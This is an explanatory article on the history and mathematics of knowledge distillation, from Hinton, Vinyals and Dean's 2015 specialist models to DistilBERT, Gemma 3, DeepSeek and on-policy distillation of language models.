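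Hinton, Vinyals and Dean found the groups of classes from the generalist's own predictions, without using the correct labels. For each pair of classes, they measured the covariance of the two probabilities, which is high when both tend to rise on the same images. They then used K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group classes with similar patterns of covariance. One group contained car models such as the Toyota Corolla E100 and the Opel Astra. Another contained tea parties, bridal showers and Easter. A group of bridges also included chimneys.

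Each of the 61 specialists covered 300 classes and had one additional output, the "dustbin" class, for everything outside its group. Each specialist started from the generalist's weights, so it did not have to relearn basic visual features, and it trained in a few days. Half of its training images came from its own classes and half from the rest of the collection.

This mixture of images overrepresents a specialist's own classes. Suppose they make up 2% of all images but half of the specialist's training set. The true odds against them are 49 to 1, but the specialist has learned even odds. Adding log 49, about 3.9, to the dustbin logit after training corrects this.

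To classify an image, the system first runs the generalist and takes its most probable class. It then runs every specialist whose group includes that class. The remaining task is to combine their outputs, which is awkward because a specialist gives only one total for the thousands of classes in its dustbin. The solution uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution q is from another distribution p:

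KL(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The system looks for the distribution q over all 15,000 classes that minimises

KL(g, q) + Σₘ KL(pᵐ, q)

where g is the generalist's distribution, pᵐ is that of specialist m, and the sum covers the specialists in use. In each specialist's term, q's probabilities for all the dustbin classes are first added together, so that the specialist constrains only their total.

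With one specialist, setting the derivatives to zero shows that q averages the two models' probabilities for each class in the specialist's group. For the dustbin, q averages the two models' total probabilities and divides the result among the dustbin's classes in the generalist's proportions. Suppose the generalist gives a picture probabilities of 0.4 for suspension bridge, 0.3 for viaduct, 0.2 for crane and 0.1 for ship, and a bridge specialist gives 0.2 for suspension bridge, 0.7 for viaduct and 0.1 for the dustbin. The combined probabilities are 0.3, 0.5, 0.13 and 0.07, so the top prediction changes from suspension bridge to viaduct. With several specialists whose dustbins overlap, there is no general formula, and the system has to find q by gradient descent on its logits, separately for each image.

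The specialists raised accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1%, a relative improvement of 4.4%. The gain was limited because 350,037 of the 677,313 test images, or 52%, belonged to classes that no specialist covered. The 61 groups had room for 18,300 classes, more than the whole collection, but they overlapped too much to include every class. On the other 48% of the images, the specialists added 6,821 correct answers, a gain of about two percentage points.

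The relative gain grew with the number of specialists that covered the correct class, from 3.4% with one to 14.1% with ten or more. Hinton and colleagues found this encouraging because it is easy to train more specialists in parallel. But the classes with many specialists were those whose probabilities varied together with those of many other classes, so they may have had more confusions for a specialist to resolve. Adding specialists for other classes might help less.

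A mixture of experts, an older design, also divides the work among several networks. A gating network learns which expert should handle each example while the experts are still learning. Hinton and colleagues accept that assigning examples by how well each expert performs is much better than clustering the inputs, but it makes training hard to parallelise because each expert's share of the data keeps changing in response to the others. The paper's specialists have fixed groups of classes, so they can train without communicating.

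### The step the paper left undone

The JFT results do not involve distillation. The specialists were trained on hard targets, with early stopping to limit overfitting, and the combined system had to run the generalist and the relevant specialists for each image. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean acknowledge at the end of the paper that they had "not yet shown" that they could distil the specialists back into the single large network.

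Hinton, Vinyals and Dean planned to limit overfitting by giving each specialist outputs for all 15,000 classes. The specialist would learn its own classes from hard targets and match the generalist's soft targets on the remaining images. The 3% experiment suggested that the soft targets would preserve most of what the generalist had learned. According to Hinton and colleagues' slides, two simpler remedies had not worked well. Small specialists lacked the general visual features they needed, and freezing the lower layers prevented small but necessary adjustments.

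In a February 2026 interview, Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Dean said that distillation grew out of the work on specialists. He recalled a collection of 300 million images and an ensemble of perhaps 50 specialists that performed much better but was impractical to serve, which led to the idea of compressing them into one model that Google could use. The paper gives different figures, 100 million images and 61 specialists, and reports a gain of only 1.1 percentage points. Dean was speaking more than a decade later and may have been thinking of other experiments on a larger version of the collection. His account of the motive is plausible, but the paper shows that compressing the specialists into one model was still an unsolved problem in March 2015.

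### Specialists in language models

Developers of language models have now taken the missing step of training a single model from specialists, though these specialists cover kinds of task instead of groups of similar classes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes one version, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company started with a single pretrained model and trained a separate copy for each domain by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The domains were writing, general questions and six specialised areas, including mathematics, programming and searching for information with software tools. The specialists then generated the training data for the final model.

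This method trains the student on text generated by the specialists. Each token serves as a hard target, so the student doesn't receive the probabilities that the specialist assigned to other tokens. Even so, DeepSeek found that models trained on this data performed only marginally below the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap.

Several developers have since used the specialists' probabilities, usually through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and a specialist scores each token. This training corrects the mistakes the student actually makes. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the reward for a token is the logarithm of the ratio of the specialist's probability for that token to the student's. The student matched or exceeded the strongest specialist in most domains.

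DeepSeek's next report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), comes closer to the 2015 plan. It describes distilling more than ten specialists into one student using their probabilities for every token in a vocabulary of over 100,000. DeepSeek used the full vocabulary because estimates based only on the tokens the student wrote were noisy and often made training unstable. The loss has no temperature, and it reverses the 2015 order of the KL divergence by putting the student's distribution first. It therefore mainly penalises the student for favouring tokens that the teacher considers unlikely, whereas the 2015 order mainly penalises it for neglecting tokens that the teacher considers likely. The model is also a mixture of experts, so DeepSeek combined this design with separately trained specialists, which Hinton and colleagues had contrasted with it.

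Other developers differ in how much of the distribution they keep. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists using full distributions, while *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven using only the probability of each token the student wrote. *Micius-Flash* (2026) merges four specialists, keeping the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and adding up the rest as a single category, with the same mathematics as the dustbin class. This discards the ratios among the least likely tokens, and Hinton said in his 2014 talk that those ratios hold most of an ensemble's knowledge.

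Using the generalist's soft targets to prevent forgetting also has a modern counterpart. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra using an earlier version of the student as the teacher in areas that no specialist covered.

Merging specialists can work less well than the developers' reports suggest. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) tested the standard on-policy method on Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. The merged student did no better than one taught by the best single specialist, and it gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. The feedback on following instructions varied several times more than the feedback on mathematics, so it dominated the student's updates. Rescaling each domain's feedback improved the result, mainly by reducing the influence of the instruction-following specialist.

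A student also may not need the specialists' probabilities. *Branch and Consolidate* cites evidence that training on the specialists' answers, filtered for correctness, can recover most of the gain if the specialists have not moved far from the student. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that well-tuned distillation on fixed data matches on-policy distillation. According to the same finding, most of the gains come from an even simpler method, which merges the specialists' weights directly, without a teacher. Merging depends on the specialists' common starting point, whereas distillation can also transfer knowledge between networks of different shapes.

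## How the paper became the standard reference

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean submitted their paper to the 2014 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), one of the field's main venues, which rejected it. Vinyals was discouraged and turned to other topics, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*.

Blockchain.News' *AI Model Distillation* (2025) reports that Dean gave the reviewers' reason in a December 2025 post, recalling that they thought the paper "unlikely to have significant impact". He may have been paraphrasing the lower of the two impact scores that reviewers had to choose between that year, which was for incremental work "unlikely to have much impact" even if correct and well executed.

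The conference did accept a paper on the same subject, in which Ba and Caruana trained shallow networks to copy deep ones. One reviewer called their contribution significant because it suggested that shallow networks could learn functions that researchers had thought only deep ones could learn. Hinton and colleagues offered a new version of a known compression technique, which may have looked like a smaller step.

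Luck probably played a part too. The organisers sent about 170 of that year's submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), the conference's programme chairs re-examined the data and estimated that half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective. The scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but some among rejected papers. This suggests the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the most influential ones.

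Hinton, Vinyals and Dean presented the work at the conference's deep learning workshop instead, and posted it on arXiv, a free online archive, on 9 March 2015. The idea was already circulating by then. The FastML blog post *Geoff Hinton's Dark Knowledge* had explained it to readers who knew of it only from Hinton's talks, and in December 2014 another group had posted an extension that trained students deeper and thinner than their teachers. The paper never appeared in conference proceedings or a journal, but it had more than 25,000 citations by July 2025, according to Quanta Magazine.

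Vinyals gave a fuller account of the work in an interview at the launch of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash model, published in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Hinton had tried the idea on MNIST, which was small enough for a laptop, and Vinyals felt they had to show it working at scale. He remembers sitting at Dean's desk while Dean wrote the code for the distillation loss. His account of the specialists matches Dean's, including the 50 models and 300 million images, but he adds that the team distilled the specialists into one model that was more accurate than any single model trained on the raw data. If so, they probably did this after the paper, since that step had not been done when it was written.

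### Earlier claims to the idea

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean did not claim to have invented the transfer of knowledge between models, though Quanta traces distillation to their 2015 paper. In the abstract, they credit Caruana and his collaborators with showing that one model can hold the knowledge of an ensemble, and say they developed that approach further using "a different compression technique". In the abstract of his October 2014 talk, Hinton called the 2006 paper by Caruana's group "widely ignored".

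The 2015 paper added the temperature and the second loss on the correct labels, and it made the method easier to use. Caruana's group had put much of its effort into generating artificial inputs for the student, because large unlabelled datasets were often unavailable. Hinton and colleagues could reuse the teacher's training set, so anyone who had trained a teacher already had the data needed to train a student.

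Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, claims priority for a system he described in 1991. It had two recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state forward. The lower network was trained to predict each item, and the upper network received only the items that the lower one failed to predict. Because it skipped everything predictable, the upper network could connect events far apart in the original sequence. Schmidhuber then trained the lower network to predict the upper network's internal states as well as the next item. To do this, the lower network had to learn to remember the same distant events, and the upper network was then no longer necessary.

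Schmidhuber has a good claim to the general idea of training one neural network to reproduce what another has learned, but a weaker claim to the 2015 method. His system had no softened class probabilities, and it was designed to learn from long sequences rather than to reduce the computation needed to run a large classifier. Copying outputs also has a practical advantage over copying internal states, because two networks that sort images into the same classes have outputs that correspond one to one, whatever their internal design, while their hidden units generally do not correspond.

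The fame of its authors must be part of why researchers cite the 2015 paper and not its predecessors. The recipe was also short enough to implement in a few lines of code, and "distillation", "soft targets" and "temperature" were convenient names for its parts. Timing probably mattered more. In 2006 few people had neural networks that were too expensive to run. Quanta points out that networks grew rapidly after 2015 and became more expensive to run, so many more engineers needed distillation.

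### DistilBERT

Google released the language model BERT in 2018 and soon used it to interpret web searches, but it was large and costly to run. In 2019, Victor Sanh and colleagues at the company Hugging Face distilled it into DistilBERT, which had 66 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million. DistilBERT ran 60% faster and kept 97% of BERT's score on a standard set of language tests. Businesses and researchers adopted it widely.

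Predicting hidden words suited soft targets well. In the sentence "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful [blank]", BERT gave high probabilities to "day" and "life", and lower ones to many reasonable alternatives such as "future" and "story". DistilBERT learned from BERT's probabilities at a raised temperature and from the actual hidden words, as in the 2015 method. A third loss made DistilBERT's internal states more like BERT's, which is closer to Schmidhuber's idea.

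Sanh and colleagues tested how much each part of DistilBERT's training contributed. Removing the loss on soft targets lowered the average test score by 3.0 points, compared with 1.5 for the loss on internal states and 0.3 for the loss on the correct words. The largest drop, 3.7 points, came from starting the student with random weights instead of the usual copy of every second layer of BERT, its teacher.

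### Next tokens as classes

Current language models mostly predict the next token instead of a hidden one, but this is still classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a class. In a November 2025 talk, transcribed in *Stanford AI Club* (2025), Dean gave the example of a sentence about someone performing a concerto. The next word in the training text is "violin", but a good teacher also rates "piano" and "trumpet" as likely. He still cited the 2015 speech experiment with 3% of the data as evidence that such probabilities help the student.

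The report on Gemma 3, a family of open models that Google released in 2025, describes distillation with a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. Storing a probability for every token at every position in trillions of tokens of text would be impractical. Google therefore sampled 256 tokens at each position, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, then set the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescaled those of the sampled tokens to sum to one. It trained the student to match the resulting distribution using a cross-entropy loss.

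In the Gemma 3 report, Google's researchers also found that a small teacher produced a better student than a large one in short training runs, but a worse one in long runs. They suspect that a weaker teacher regularises the student more, and that this outweighs its poorer information only when training is brief. If they are right, both explanations of the 2015 digit result hold, and the length of training determines which matters more.

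Google also uses distillation to make its cheaper Gemini models. Dean told Latent Space that the large model's logits let a small model keep benefiting from many passes over the same data, which it could not do with hard labels alone. He said that for several generations, the small "Flash" model has matched or beaten the previous generation's larger "Pro" model. Improvements in data and design presumably account for some of this.

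### Temperature in language models

Later distillation methods have kept the soft targets more often than the temperature. In *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, Luong and Chen (2026) observe that most distillation methods for large language models leave T at 1. They trace this to a 2016 study of machine translation by Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush, who got their best results with T at 1.

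Luong and Chen argue that this has distorted a choice between two losses. One is the KL divergence in the 2015 order, with the teacher's distribution first. The other reverses the order, and many recent methods prefer it because it does better at T = 1. With the teacher first, the gradient on the student's logit zᵢ is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, as derived earlier. With the student first, it is

(qᵢ/T²) · (Δᵢ − average of Δ), where Δᵢ = zᵢ − vᵢ

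The average weights each token by the student's softened probability for it.

In the first formula, a higher temperature changes the target p, so unlikely tokens begin to count. In the second, the teacher appears only through its raw logits v, which the temperature does not affect, so raising T there mainly shrinks the gradient and spreads the weights qᵢ more evenly. The difference disappears at very high temperatures, where both formulas reduce to the logit matching of the 2015 paper.

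Luong and Chen tested this on older models, distilling a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 0.1 billion, and an OPT model with 6.7 billion into one with 1.3 billion. The scores, averaged over three benchmarks, measure how much the wording of a student's answers overlaps with that of reference answers.

| Student | Order of the KL divergence | T = 1 | Tuned T |
|---|---|---|---|
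| GPT-2 | Teacher first | 19.7 | 25.5 |
| GPT-2 | Student first | 23.2 | 23.7 |
| OPT | Teacher first | 25.0 | 29.1 |
| OPT | Student first | 25.2 | 28.6 |

For comparison, the GPT-2 teacher scored 28.2 and the OPT teacher 29.8. Tuning the temperature improved the results with all seven losses that Luong and Chen tried, and it reversed the ranking of the two losses in the table. When they tested individual temperatures, the best values were mostly between 2 and 3.5, closer to the 2015 paper's setting for speech than to the 20 it used for digits.

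The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. In another comparison, the small GPT-2 student with the 2015 loss improved only from 19.4 to 21.0 over five benchmarks. For OPT, reversing the order of the divergence barely changed the gain. Overlap in wording is also a crude measure of an answer's quality. The experiments left out on-policy distillation, so they do not show whether the newest methods would benefit.

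### Learning from the student's own text

In the 2015 recipe, the transfer set is fixed before training starts. Lu (2025) explains in *On-Policy Distillation*, written for the company Thinking Machines, why this causes a problem for language models. A student that trains on the teacher's text sees only situations the teacher gets into. If, early in an answer, it makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it has to continue from a passage unlike anything in its training. Its errors can then compound, and the problem gets worse as answers get longer.

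Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by having the student write its own answers, but it usually scores each answer only once. A student that answers "21" to a mathematics question learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it confused the order of operations or made an arithmetic slip. On-policy distillation, which several developers use to merge specialists, avoids both problems. Lu compares the teacher to a chess coach who grades each of the pupil's moves.

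The loss is the KL divergence KL(q‖p), where q is the student's distribution and p is the teacher's. This order is convenient because the divergence is then the average of log(q/p) over tokens drawn from q, and the student's text already consists of such tokens. The method keeps the teacher's probabilities from the 2015 recipe but drops the fixed transfer set and the loss on correct labels.

### Distillation without the probabilities

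Developers now also use the word "distillation" for training on a teacher's text alone, as DeepSeek did with its specialists. The best-known examples are six smaller models that DeepSeek released in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, and used them to train existing Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

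The 32-billion-parameter student trained on R1's text solved 72.6% of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition, whereas the same base model trained directly by reinforcement learning solved 47.0%. Much of the useful information in R1's outputs was evidently in the steps of its solutions, which text conveys well. DeepSeek had full access to R1's probabilities, but Qwen and Llama divide text into different tokens than R1 does, so their outputs do not correspond one to one with R1's. Training on text avoids this problem.

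In principle, text carries the probabilities too. Lu notes that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so training on it has the same objective on average. But each sample contains only one token for a given context. If a teacher gives "trumpet" a probability of 1%, it would take about a hundred samples from the same context for the word to appear once. At a probability of one in a million, it would take about a million. Long passages hardly ever recur word for word, so in practice the student gets one sample per context and has to infer the alternatives from similar passages. The very small probabilities that Hinton called dark knowledge are the hardest to recover this way.

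This matters most to outsiders, because a company that sells access to a model usually provides its text and at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Quanta Magazine concludes that a third party cannot secretly distil a closed model in the original sense, but can still learn a good deal by asking it questions and training on the answers. The NovaSky lab at Berkeley spent less than $450 training Sky-T1 this way, and the resulting reasoning model performed about as well as a much larger open one. But Lu cites a 2023 study in which student models picked up a teacher's style and confidence without necessarily becoming as accurate. Current disputes over copying rivals' models, such as the allegation that DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's o1 without permission, are mainly about training on generated text.
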